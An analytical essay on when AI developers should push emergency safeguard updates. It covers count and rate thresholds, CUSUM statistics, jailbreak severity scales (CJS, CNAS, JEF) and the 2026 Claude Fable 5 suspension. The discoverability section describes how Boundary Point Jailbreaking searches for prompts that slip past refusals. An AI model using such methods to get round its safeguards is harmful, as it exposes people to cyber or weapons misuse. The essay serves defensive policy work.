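In the EU, the United States, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, Visa classes a merchant as excessive if its ratio is at least 1.5% and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. Until April 2026 the ratio limit was 2.2%. Latin America and the Caribbean have the same limits. In Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the ratio limit is still 2.2%, but 150 cases are enough if they are worth at least $75,000. Acquirers have stricter limits because their ratio averages over many merchants. An acquirer is "above standard" at 0.5% and excessive at 0.7%. The merchant limits apply only if the acquirer has not reached either level.

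A merchant has to meet both conditions. Three invented merchants show why:

| Merchant | Settled transactions in the month | Fraud reports and disputes | Ratio | Excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pottery shop | 40 | 2 | 5% | No, too few cases |
| Large retailer | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% | No, ratio too low |
| Ticket seller | 120,000 | 1,900 | 1.6% | Yes |

The ratio alone would lead Visa to pursue the pottery shop over two unhappy customers, while the count alone would lead it to pursue the large retailer, which has a good record but a huge business. Ami Patel, an executive at Visa, said the company chose the minimum of 1,500 to leave out normal business fluctuations. This makes statistical sense, because if disputes occur independently, a merchant that expects 1,500 of them will usually be within about 40 of that number, or 3%, while a shop that expects two could easily have none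 or four.

Visa takes the same approach to card testing, in which criminals try many card details to see which are valid. A merchant exceeds the limits when at least 300,000 of its authorisation requests are card tests and these make up at least 20% of the total.

The EU and Visa thresholds both use a count and a percentage. Under the EU rules, exceeding either one is enough, so a large company cannot disregard a serious incident because it is small relative to the company's size. Visa requires both, so fewer businesses exceed its limits. Visa's method makes sense for fraud and disputes, which every large merchant has and the network can tolerate. It would be a poor model for dangerous misuse of AI, because a developer with a hundred times as many users as its rival should not be allowed to ignore a hundred times as many people getting help with a weapon. For that kind of harm, the EU's method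 is better, and a count alone may be better still.

### False alarms and delay for a weekly count

Suppose a developer counts confirmed bypasses each week and issues an update when there are six or more. Suppose also that it sees every bypass, which no real developer does, and that bypasses normally average two a week.

If the bypasses occur independently and at a steady average rate, they form what statisticians call a Poisson process. With an average of λ a week, the probability of exactly n bypasses in one week is

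P(n) = e^(−λ) × λ^n ÷ n!

For λ = 2, the probability of five or fewer bypasses is 0.983, which leaves a probability of 0.0166 for six or more. The trigger will therefore give a false alarm about once every 60 weeks (1 ÷ 0.0166).

If the danger rises and the average doubles to four bypasses a week, the probability of six or more in one week becomes 0.215, and the trigger takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.215, or about 4.7 weeks, to fire. By then there have been about 19 bypasses, instead of the nine expected at the old rate. In about one case in eleven, the trigger has still not fired after ten weeks.

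Other thresholds trade one problem for the other:

| Threshold (bypasses in one week) | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 5 | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 6 | 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| 7 | 221 weeks | 9.0 weeks |
| 8 | 912 weeks | 19.6 weeks |

The invented company's earlier threshold of three would be far too low here. With an average of two bypasses a week, it would give a false alarm about every three weeks if bypasses were counted by calendar week, and more often under the company's rule, which counts them over any seven consecutive days.

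A doubling of the incident rate is hard to detect with a weekly count. But if someone publishes an effective jailbreak and the average jumps to ten incidents a week, a threshold of six has a 93% chance of being reached in the first week. Slow detection is therefore a problem mainly when the incident rate rises gradually.

The assumption that bypasses are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. People who find a jailbreak tend to share it, so bypasses arrive in clusters. Suppose they always come in pairs because each discoverer tells one friend, with an average of one pair a week. The average is still two bypasses a week, but three pairs in a week are enough for an alarm, which happens about every 12 weeks instead of every 60. A developer should therefore set its threshold from its own records of how much the weekly count varies. Without such records, it can count techniques instead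 of bypasses, which removes much of the clustering.

### Adding up small excesses

A weekly count has no memory. Weeks with four, five, four and five bypasses are clearly unusual when the normal level is two, but none of them reaches six. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which statisticians developed for quality control in factories, solves this by keeping a running total of the excess:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + X(t) − k)

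X(t) is the number of bypasses in week t, and S(t) is the running total after that week. The allowance k is subtracted every week, so the total grows only when the count is higher than k. The total never drops below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset a later rise. The trigger fires when S(t) reaches a limit h, and the total then resets to zero.

The allowance usually lies about halfway between the normal rate and the rate that the developer wants to detect. Between two and four, that gives k = 3. With a limit of h = 4, five weeks might go as follows:

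| Week | Bypasses | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 3, raised to zero | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 + 5 − 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 + 4 − 3 | 4, and the trigger fires |

The threshold of six would not have fired in any of these weeks.

On the same assumptions as before, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 85 weeks. If the total is at zero when the rate doubles, the chart takes 4.2 weeks on average to fire. It is better than the weekly threshold of six on both measures (60 weeks and 4.7 weeks), though it fires only half a week sooner. The advantage is larger for a developer that wants very few false alarms. With h = 5, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 190 weeks and takes 5.2 weeks to fire. A weekly threshold of seven has a similar false-alarm rate, once in 221 weeks, but takes 9.0 weeks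 to fire.

CUSUM is harder to explain to a regulator or a customer than "six in a week", and the developer has to decide in advance how large a rise it wants to catch. CUSUM also depends heavily on knowing the normal level. If bypasses rise from two a week to three because the model has gained users, the weekly count will equal the allowance on average, and ordinary variation will soon push the total to the limit. The simple threshold has the same weakness, giving a false alarm about every 12 weeks at three bypasses a week.

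### Choosing a threshold by cost

Neither method tells the developer how many false alarms to accept. That depends on what an unnecessary update costs compared with a week's delay. The cost of a week's delay is the additional harm that the higher rate of bypasses causes. The expected cost of a trigger, from one real rise in danger to the next, is roughly

cost = U × (normal weeks ÷ average weeks between false alarms) + W × average delay in weeks

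where U is the cost of an unnecessary update and W is the cost of a week's delay. Suppose that U is $100,000 and that the rate of bypasses doubles once after every 52 normal weeks. The following table gives the total for three values of W, in thousands of dollars.

| Threshold | W = $10,000 | W = $50,000 | W = $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 761 | 831 | 1,272 |
| 5 | 301 | 409 | **1,082** |
| 6 | 133 | **319** | 1,482 |
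| 7 | **114** | 475 | 2,734 |
| 8 | 201 | 984 | 5,873 |

The best threshold, in bold, falls from seven to five as delay becomes more expensive. Six is best whenever a week's delay costs between about one seventh of the cost of an unnecessary update and nearly the full cost, so a developer that can only guess at its costs may still choose the right threshold or miss it by one. At the middle value, the CUSUM chart with h = 4 would cost about $273,000, some 15% less than the best weekly threshold.

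The best threshold also depends on how often danger rises. With five normal years between rises instead of one, false alarms have more time to accumulate, and at W = $50,000 the best threshold goes up from six to seven.

The calculation works less well for the gravest misuse, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a week in which a few more people can get help with a biological weapon. Very high estimates lower the threshold so far that ordinary weeks exceed it, and a developer that takes such estimates seriously should probably stop waiting for a weekly count to rise.

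False alarms are less disruptive if the first response is a small one. Mastercard has taken this approach with newer merchants since July 2026. McGirr (2026) reports in *Mastercard's scam merchant initiative explained* that an investigation may follow if refunds and chargebacks exceed 5% of a merchant's purchases over 30 days, provided there are at least 500 transactions. That can mean as few as 26 cases, against Visa's 1,500. McGirr, a chargeback consultant, warns that fast growth or shipping delays can put honest businesses over the limit. But the acquirer must first investigate, within 72 hours, and it cuts the merchant off only if it confirms a scam. Visa also sends acquirers an early warning as they approach its limits. An AI developer could likewise start an internal review after four bypasses in a week, and update the model only after six or if the review finds that an update is needed.

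### The denominator problem

A growing number of users raises the incident count even when nothing else has changed. A rate can adjust for this growth, but it can also mislead more badly than a count because it changes when the denominator does.

Suppose a developer records 1,000 adversarial attempts in a week, of which 50 succeed, for a bypass rate of 5%. The next week has the same 1,000 attempts and 50 successes, but a website also republishes an old jailbreak that no longer works, and people try it 9,000 times. The bypass rate falls to 0.5%. A trigger set at 2% would fire in the first week but not in the second, although the harm is the same. When people stop trying the old jailbreak, the rate returns to 5% and the trigger fires again, although the danger hasn't changed. An attacker could also lower the rate on purpose by sending attempts that are meant to fail.

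Watching only the rate can make a problem seem to shrink while the harm grows. In Canada, the rate of fraud connected with card testing fell by 28.8% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while the money lost to it rose by 11.7%, according to Visa figures in Investing News Network's *Visa Report*.

Counting the attempts themselves is no safer. Worldwide, the volume of card testing was 35% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but related losses were 21.4% lower, according to Nairametrics' *Visa Report* (2026). Visa attributes part of the fall in losses to better blocking. A developer that updated its model whenever attempts surged would often be reacting to attacks that its safeguards had already stopped.

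A developer could also divide the number of bypasses by the number of users or requests instead of attempts, and each gives a different rate. If the model in the example has one million users who send 20 million requests a week, the 50 bypasses are 5 per 100,000 users, or 2.5 per million requests.

| Denominator | What the rate describes | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How well the safeguards hold against the attacks people are currently trying | Waves of failed copies; disagreement over what counts as an attempt |
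| Users | How common successful misuse is among the people using the model | People with many accounts; growth in ordinary customers |
| Requests | How much of the model's traffic consists of successful misuse | Automated customers who send millions of harmless requests |

The rate per attempt comes closest to measuring how well the safeguards work, but it is also the easiest to distort. The developer has to recognise failed attempts, and it is often unclear whether a clumsy question about explosives was an attack or curiosity. If a new classifier labels more of these questions as attacks, the rate falls even though the safeguards have not improved.

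The rate per user is steadier, since user numbers rarely change tenfold in a week. It allows sensible comparisons over time or between products of different sizes. It works best when the developer counts users with at least one bypass, so that one person with 50 successes does not look like 50 people, although someone who used 50 accounts still would. The rate per request is the least informative of the three for this purpose. One company that connects the model to its customer-service system could double the traffic to 40 million requests and halve the rate to 1.25 per million, with no change in the number of bypasses.

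All three have a more basic fault as emergency triggers. Harm depends on how many people get dangerous help and what they do with it, and dividing by the number of harmless users does not reduce it. If users and bypasses both double, the rate per user stays the same while twice as many attackers succeed. A developer should therefore decide whether to act based on the count, and use rates to find out why the count has changed. A higher count with the same rate per user suggests that the model has become more popular. If the rate per user has also risen, a new jailbreak may be spreading.

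The developer can also remove the denominator problem by running the same collection of known attacks against the model every week and recording the share that succeeds. Anthropic's retraining experiment used such a fixed set. Attackers cannot add attempts to this test, and a rise in the success rate means that some change to the system has weakened it. The test cannot detect techniques missing from the collection, so it can supplement a count of real bypasses but not replace it.

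### Trivial and catastrophic bypasses

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they treat every bypass as equal. The weekly trigger would go off if six people tricked a model into writing crude insults, but not if one person obtained a workable plan for a nerve agent. Better statistics cannot fix this, because the count does not record severity.

The usual reply is to sort bypasses into severity bands and count each band separately. A developer might leave the lowest band to its regular releases, apply a threshold of six a week to the middle band, and act on a single case in the highest. The EU's NIS2 rules work similarly. A company has to add up affected users or losses to decide whether an ordinary disruption is significant, but an incident that has caused or could cause a death is significant regardless of those totals.

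Separate bands are better than a points system, in which a trivial bypass might score one point and a catastrophic one 100. With those scores, 100 insults would count as much as the nerve agent, and the developer would have to justify treating them as equal.

Splitting the count by severity leaves fewer cases in each band, which weakens the statistics. Suppose one bypass in 40 belongs to the highest band. At two bypasses a week, that is one serious case every 20 weeks on average. If the rate of serious cases then doubles, the average gap shrinks to ten weeks, and it would take many months of records to tell the change from chance. A CUSUM chart would not help much with so few events. In the highest band, the developer therefore has to respond to each case individually, as CISA does with a newly exploited flaw. Weekly thresholds are useful only for misuse that is common enough to count and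 mild enough to tolerate for a few weeks. This approach depends on the developer putting each bypass in the right band quickly.

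## Severity scores for jailbreaks

A developer can sort bypasses into severity bands quickly only if its analysts agree on what makes one worse than another. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and they had no common terms for settling the question. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a less restricted model for defensive security work.

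Developers will probably always have jailbreaks to rank by severity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

The severity scales that security teams use for software are poorly suited to jailbreaks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated 56 attacks on language models with CVSS, SSVC and two other common methods, and the scores barely differed between types of attack. The scores combined ratings from three language models, which may have been bad at telling the attacks apart. Even so, CVSS was designed for flaws in code and does not measure what an attacker learns from a jailbreak, which matters most.

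### How the CJS scale works

The scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for information only, and CJS-1 to CJS-4 stand for low, medium, high and critical severity. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information | Other tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
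| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

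Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in handling language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a whole day but then produces attack code few criminals could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The quality of the output also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to tell which three.

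Graders score capability gain first. If it is zero, they stop, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise they add up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. They can then raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- One of the outputs is severe enough on its own, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
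- The developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.
- The jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with others that the developer has not yet fixed.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes published examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input fields, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain it.

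Scoring a jailbreak CJS-0 when it adds no capability solves a problem with simple incident counts. The three students who got past the invented company's classifier for help with ordinary debugging would not trigger an emergency update, because their jailbreaks would all score CJS-0. The rule also fits Anthropic's policy on finding vulnerabilities. If many widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants its own model to find it too, because blocking the request would hinder defenders while attackers could simply use another model.

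The rule can miss a technique that adds nothing alone but makes a second jailbreak far more effective. The third reason for raising a level covers combinations, but graders who follow the rules literally will stop at zero and never reach a total they could raise. They can avoid this by scoring the combination as a single jailbreak.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds this flaw, and scores the jailbreak's severity at different dates.

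Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak has a high capability gain. If the technique works only on Log4Shell, it scores zero for breadth, which keeps the total down. Graders could still raise the level, because the first reason Anthropic lists for doing so is a new critical flaw in widely used software.

Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it provides no capability gain, and scoring stops at CJS-0. This score reflects the tools available to everyone else, since the model would behave the same way if scanners could not detect Log4Shell.

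A fixed baseline for severity scores would soon be useless. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that today's advanced capabilities may become commonplace defensive practice. If the baseline were still the tools of 2021, almost any jailbreak of a current model would look like an emergency.

But a moving baseline makes the score a poor measure of change over time. Suppose a developer updates its model whenever analysts find three jailbreaks at CJS-3 or above in a month. As public tools improve, fewer jailbreaks reach CJS-3, so the developer updates the model less often even if the safeguards are no stronger. To interpret the trend, the developer would need to record the date of each score and the public tools used as the baseline.

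Comparing against a baseline can also miss a danger that several companies create together. Suppose five developers release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each can point out that the other four models give the same help, score its own jailbreak at zero and leave it open. Fixing all five models would take the capability away from attackers. The usual defence for leaving a jailbreak open is that one developer's fix would not, which is true of each company separately. Graders could prevent this problem by counting other models as existing tools only for what they do without being jailbroken.

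A jailbreak's score can become too high or too low over time. The jailbreak becomes less serious as public tools come to offer the same capabilities. It becomes more serious if someone posts it online, writes a script that applies it automatically, or finds that it works for other types of attack. A new model may also give better answers to the same jailbreak. The rule against lowering a level restricts graders' judgement only within one assessment. It doesn't rule out a lower score later, since the Log4Shell example includes one. However, the draft has no rule on when to rescore a jailbreak.

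A developer should promptly rescore an unblocked jailbreak when the technique leaks or a more capable model comes out. An outdated low score could delay an urgent fix, while an outdated high score mostly creates some unnecessary work. A blocked jailbreak needs a new score only if it starts working again, so rescoring every old finding would waste effort.

### Two other ways to grade a jailbreak

CNAS proposed its own four axes in June 2026, for use by the US government. *Universality* is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one domain, or several domains. *Depth* is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long agentic task. *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting content is, and capabilities that people can already get elsewhere rank low. *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to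 anyone who can copy a published prompt.

Under the CNAS proposal, two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it and its variants on models from different companies, and judge how serious it is. The proposal does not include a points system for severity.

At the other extreme, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* reduces a jailbreak to a number from 0 to 10. 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and uses the framework to rank what they send in. The formula is

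JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of individual models it affects. RT, or retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works, and RT is zero if the technique cannot be adapted to other subjects. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality.

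Vendors then contribute 0.15 to the sum in brackets, models 0.105, retargetability 0.2 and fidelity 0.24. The sum is 0.695, so the jailbreak scores 6.95.

This score can also change even if the jailbreak stays the same. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* put the maximum number of models in the calculation at 10, and the current maximum is 31. If the jailbreak in the example still affects only seven models, BM falls from 7/10 to 7/31 and the score drops to 6.24.

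0DIN measures fidelity with standard tests, including requests for instructions for making illegal drugs, a nerve agent and anthrax, and for the opening of a Harry Potter book, which the model should refuse to reproduce. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* lists seven scoring modules, including new ones on the misuse of gene editing and on copyright in general, but none on cyberattacks. The formula also gives every subject the same weight in retargetability, so getting a model to reproduce a children's novel counts as much as getting it to explain how to make a nerve agent.

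### One jailbreak on three scales

Suppose a security researcher finds a jailbreak that works on only one model, the most capable on the market. After hours of careful prompting, the model works alone for a day and produces reliable attacks on many kinds of software, including some attacks that experts could not have written. The jailbreak does not work for drugs, weapons or any other subject. The researcher reports it privately.

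| Scale | What raises the severity | What lowers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS | Capability gain and breadth | Skilled prompting; a secret technique | A total well short of the maximum, which graders may raise |
| CNAS | Severe unlocks; works through a long agentic task | One domain; one sophisticated finder | No total; officials weigh the four ratings |
| JEF | Answers of, say, 90% quality | One vendor, one model, one subject | 10 × (0.25 × 1/5 + 0.15 × 1/31 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 3.2 |

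The JEF score is low because JEF gives higher scores to techniques that work in many places. That makes sense for an organisation that sells or shares findings about the whole industry, but a developer would be unwise to ignore a jailbreak just because it affects only its own model. The CNAS axes give the most weight to the model's day of independent work, which has no separate axis on the CJS scale.

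The scores also respond differently to later events. If the researcher posts the technique online, its discoverability on the CJS scale goes from zero to the maximum and its CNAS diffusion rating rises too, but its JEF score remains 3.2. If free tools can do all the same things a year later, the jailbreak falls to CJS-0 and its unlocks become minor under the CNAS approach. Its JEF score is still 3.2 because JEF has no baseline.

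JEF can also overrate a jailbreak. A role-playing prompt that works on all five vendors, 20 of 31 models and every test subject, with answers of 80% quality, scores 8.9, but it is CJS-0 if it produces only beginner-level attack code. Capability gain is the better guide for an emergency update against cyber misuse, so the CJS scale and the CNAS axes are more useful than JEF for that purpose. JEF's advantage is that two people with the same test results will get the same score.

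### Adding ranks

Security specialists had long objected that CVSS did arithmetic on categories, and the objection also applies to the CJS scale. The scores on each axis are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without measuring the distance between them. A capability gain of 4 is greater than one of 3, but nobody knows by how much, or whether the difference matters as much as one point of discoverability.

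Suppose, for simplicity, that all four axes run from 0 to 4, and consider two invented jailbreaks:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret technique that gives experts new attacks | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Widely known trick that saves beginners some time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The totals are equal, although most security teams would fix the first jailbreak sooner.

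The best defence of adding is that Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit. If every extra point on any axis tripled the expected harm, adding points would be equivalent to multiplying harms:

3^7 = 3^4 × 3^2 × 3^1 × 3^0

Multiplying the factors is reasonable because total harm depends on how much a jailbreak helps each attacker, how many kinds of attack it covers, and how many people can use it. Stopping when the capability gain is zero also makes sense, since the product would be zero.

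This works only if a point multiplies harm by the same factor on every axis, and the draft gives no evidence that it does. If a point of capability gain multiplied harm by ten and a point on any other axis only doubled it, the secret technique would be 125 times as harmful as the beginners' trick, even though their totals are equal. Graders could raise the secret technique's level if its score was too low, but they could not lower the level of the beginners' trick if its score was too high, so the scheme would produce some false alarms.

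A decision tree like the one in CISA's 2026 directive avoids adding scores together. It could set a short deadline for fixing a jailbreak that gives expert-level help, even if the technique is secret, and never set one for a jailbreak that only saves beginners time. The security organisation OWASP has integrated this method into its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a broader scheme that Resilient Cyber says is at version 0.8. Whoever writes the tree still has to judge which combinations are urgent, but others can see and dispute each judgement more easily than they could with a total score of seven.

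### Guessing whether attackers know

Discoverability is easy to score once a jailbreak is on a public forum. Before that, the developer knows how long the person or team that found it for the developer took, but someone else might have found it faster without disclosing it.

Estimates of how hard a jailbreak is to find can also become outdated quickly. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a more systematic way to search. The method adds random distortions to refused prompts until some get through. It then removes the distortions while improving the attack, using the share of prompts that get through as a score. CNAS reports that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A developer that had assumed such a search would take months would have scored discoverability too low.

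A rough estimate is better than none when a developer has 20 findings and enough staff to fix five, and the developer can raise the score if the technique spreads. But a low score can delay the repair during the period when a fix would protect the most people. A developer could avoid this by assuming that attackers know the technique unless it has evidence to the contrary, as FedRAMP does for automated exploits. It would then need evidence that the technique is secret before extending a deadline.

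Scoring discoverability also gives researchers a reason to publish. If a developer ignores a private report because the technique is still secret, the researcher can make the problem urgent by posting the technique publicly. Developers that want private reports therefore have to act on them even when the discoverability score is zero.

### Who does the grading

Anthropic's draft lets developers grade jailbreaks of their own models. A high severity level may lead to an expensive update and awkward questions from the government, so developers have a reason to prefer a low one. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining the scoring systems for their own flaws, and proposes that an independent body such as OWASP take charge of the scale. The proposal comes from a founding member of OWASP's rival scheme, but developers still have a conflict of interest.

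The ban on lowering a level gives limited protection because it applies only after the developer has scored the axes. Capability gain is the easiest axis to manipulate. A developer can choose a generous list of existing tools for comparison, which can reduce the gain to zero and end the scoring immediately.

Developers have the best information about a jailbreak. They can see how a classifier responded, repeat the attack hundreds of times and search past conversations for the same technique. A common scale lets a researcher or an agency grade the jailbreak separately and identify the axis on which they disagree with the developer. The most practical arrangement is probably for developers to set a provisional level immediately and an outside body to check the serious cases, including those the developer scored at zero. CNAS's proposal would provide such a body in the United States, though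 its assessors would need enough access to the model to reproduce the attack.

Neither a developer nor an agency can fully grade how severe a jailbreak is in a customer's product. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to neglect to adjust scores for this difference, as they did with CVSS. A developer can reduce the problem by grading each jailbreak for the most powerful tools that it lets customers connect to the model.

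### From cyberattacks to biology

Anthropic designed the CJS scale for cyberattacks, where one answer can be enough to cause serious harm. Anthropic expects a biological weapons project to need dozens of answers, so a jailbreak that unlocks only one step would be of little use, while one that unlocks every step could be disastrous. Breadth is therefore almost a precondition for serious harm in biology, but it is only one of the four scores on the CJS scale, and a jailbreak can score zero on it and still be rated severe.

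Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic asks researchers for universal jailbreaks that get past the classifiers protecting its models against weapons misuse, whereas its cyber programme also accepts narrower jailbreaks.

Capability gain is also harder to measure in biology. An analyst can check within minutes whether another model finds the same software flaw. Testing whether a model's advice would help a novice in a laboratory takes a long experiment, and nobody should test the most dangerous advice by following it. Leaving low-scoring jailbreaks open has less benefit in biology, because defenders cannot fix weaknesses in the human body the way they patch software.

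The four questions are still worth asking about a biological jailbreak, because how much help it gives, how much of the project it covers, and who can use it all affect the danger. But the CJS scale's method of combining the answers does not transfer to biology. A version for biology might multiply capability gain by breadth, or require a minimum score on both before a jailbreak could reach the upper levels.

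### From a band to a deadline

None of the three scales is a complete trigger. They supply a quantity to observe, but mostly leave open what must happen at a certain value and by when:

| Scale | Threshold | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS | The "most severe class" of jailbreak | Anthropic starts preliminary mitigations | "Immediately", once it has confirmed the severity |
| CNAS | None | The government chooses a response that matches the risk | None |
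| JEF | 70% on a standard test, or 80% for Harry Potter | 0DIN accepts the jailbreak for a reward | None |

Only Anthropic has promised to change a model, in the June announcement that outlined the scale. The July draft sets no action or deadline for any level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Even for the most severe class, Anthropic's promise specifies when mitigations begin but not when they must work. That start is also uncertain, because it depends on a confirmation that is delayed if the severity is disputed.

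Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Active use is a criterion for CISA's KEV catalog but is not one of the four CJS axes. A jailbreak could therefore score the maximum on all four before anyone has used it in an attack, and Anthropic has not specified whether that would be enough for the immediate response.

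A developer could complete the trigger with its own short table of responses and deadlines. The table might require a retrained classifier within 72 hours for CJS-3 and restricted access within 24 hours for CJS-4, with a named person responsible for each. The deadline should run from when the developer receives a credible report, so that slow grading does not extend it. If the developer has not settled the level after a day, it could apply the deadline for the highest level still in dispute.

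## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 as a test case

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak, and Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's legal briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. No agreed trigger covered the situation, so the case is useful for comparing how an incident count, a confirmed-exploitation rule or a severity score would have applied to the same facts.

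### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Project Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the public. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that one outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and got no harmful answer to any single-message request about cyberattacks. However, Anthropic reported in the model's documentation, which CNAS cites, that the UK's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

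On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior US officials that its researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5. Officials then spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to press accounts collected in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

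A source familiar with Anthropic said nobody had told the company of a national security threat beforehand. But the company at least knew about the complaint, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in several calls with officials that Amazon's finding was a narrow bypass.

The order's legal basis was broader than the jailbreak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and on a rule that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs an export licence. The stated concern was that the models could reach foreign military intelligence, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A ban by nationality addresses that concern, but on its own it would not have stopped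 American criminals from using the same jailbreak.

On 26 June the department sent a letter allowing a limited group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks" but reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

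The order therefore had an action, a deadline and a decision-maker, but no public threshold. Just Security urged the department to explain what the threat was and what Anthropic had to do to remove it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

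### Two accounts of severity

The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that Amodei had refused. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes his post and points out that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, its main cloud provider and a competitor.

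The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a better argument for intervening. A model this capable may pose risks that would prompt a government to act against any other technology if users can easily jailbreak the model. This argument depends on the jailbreak giving access to the dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic denied that it did.

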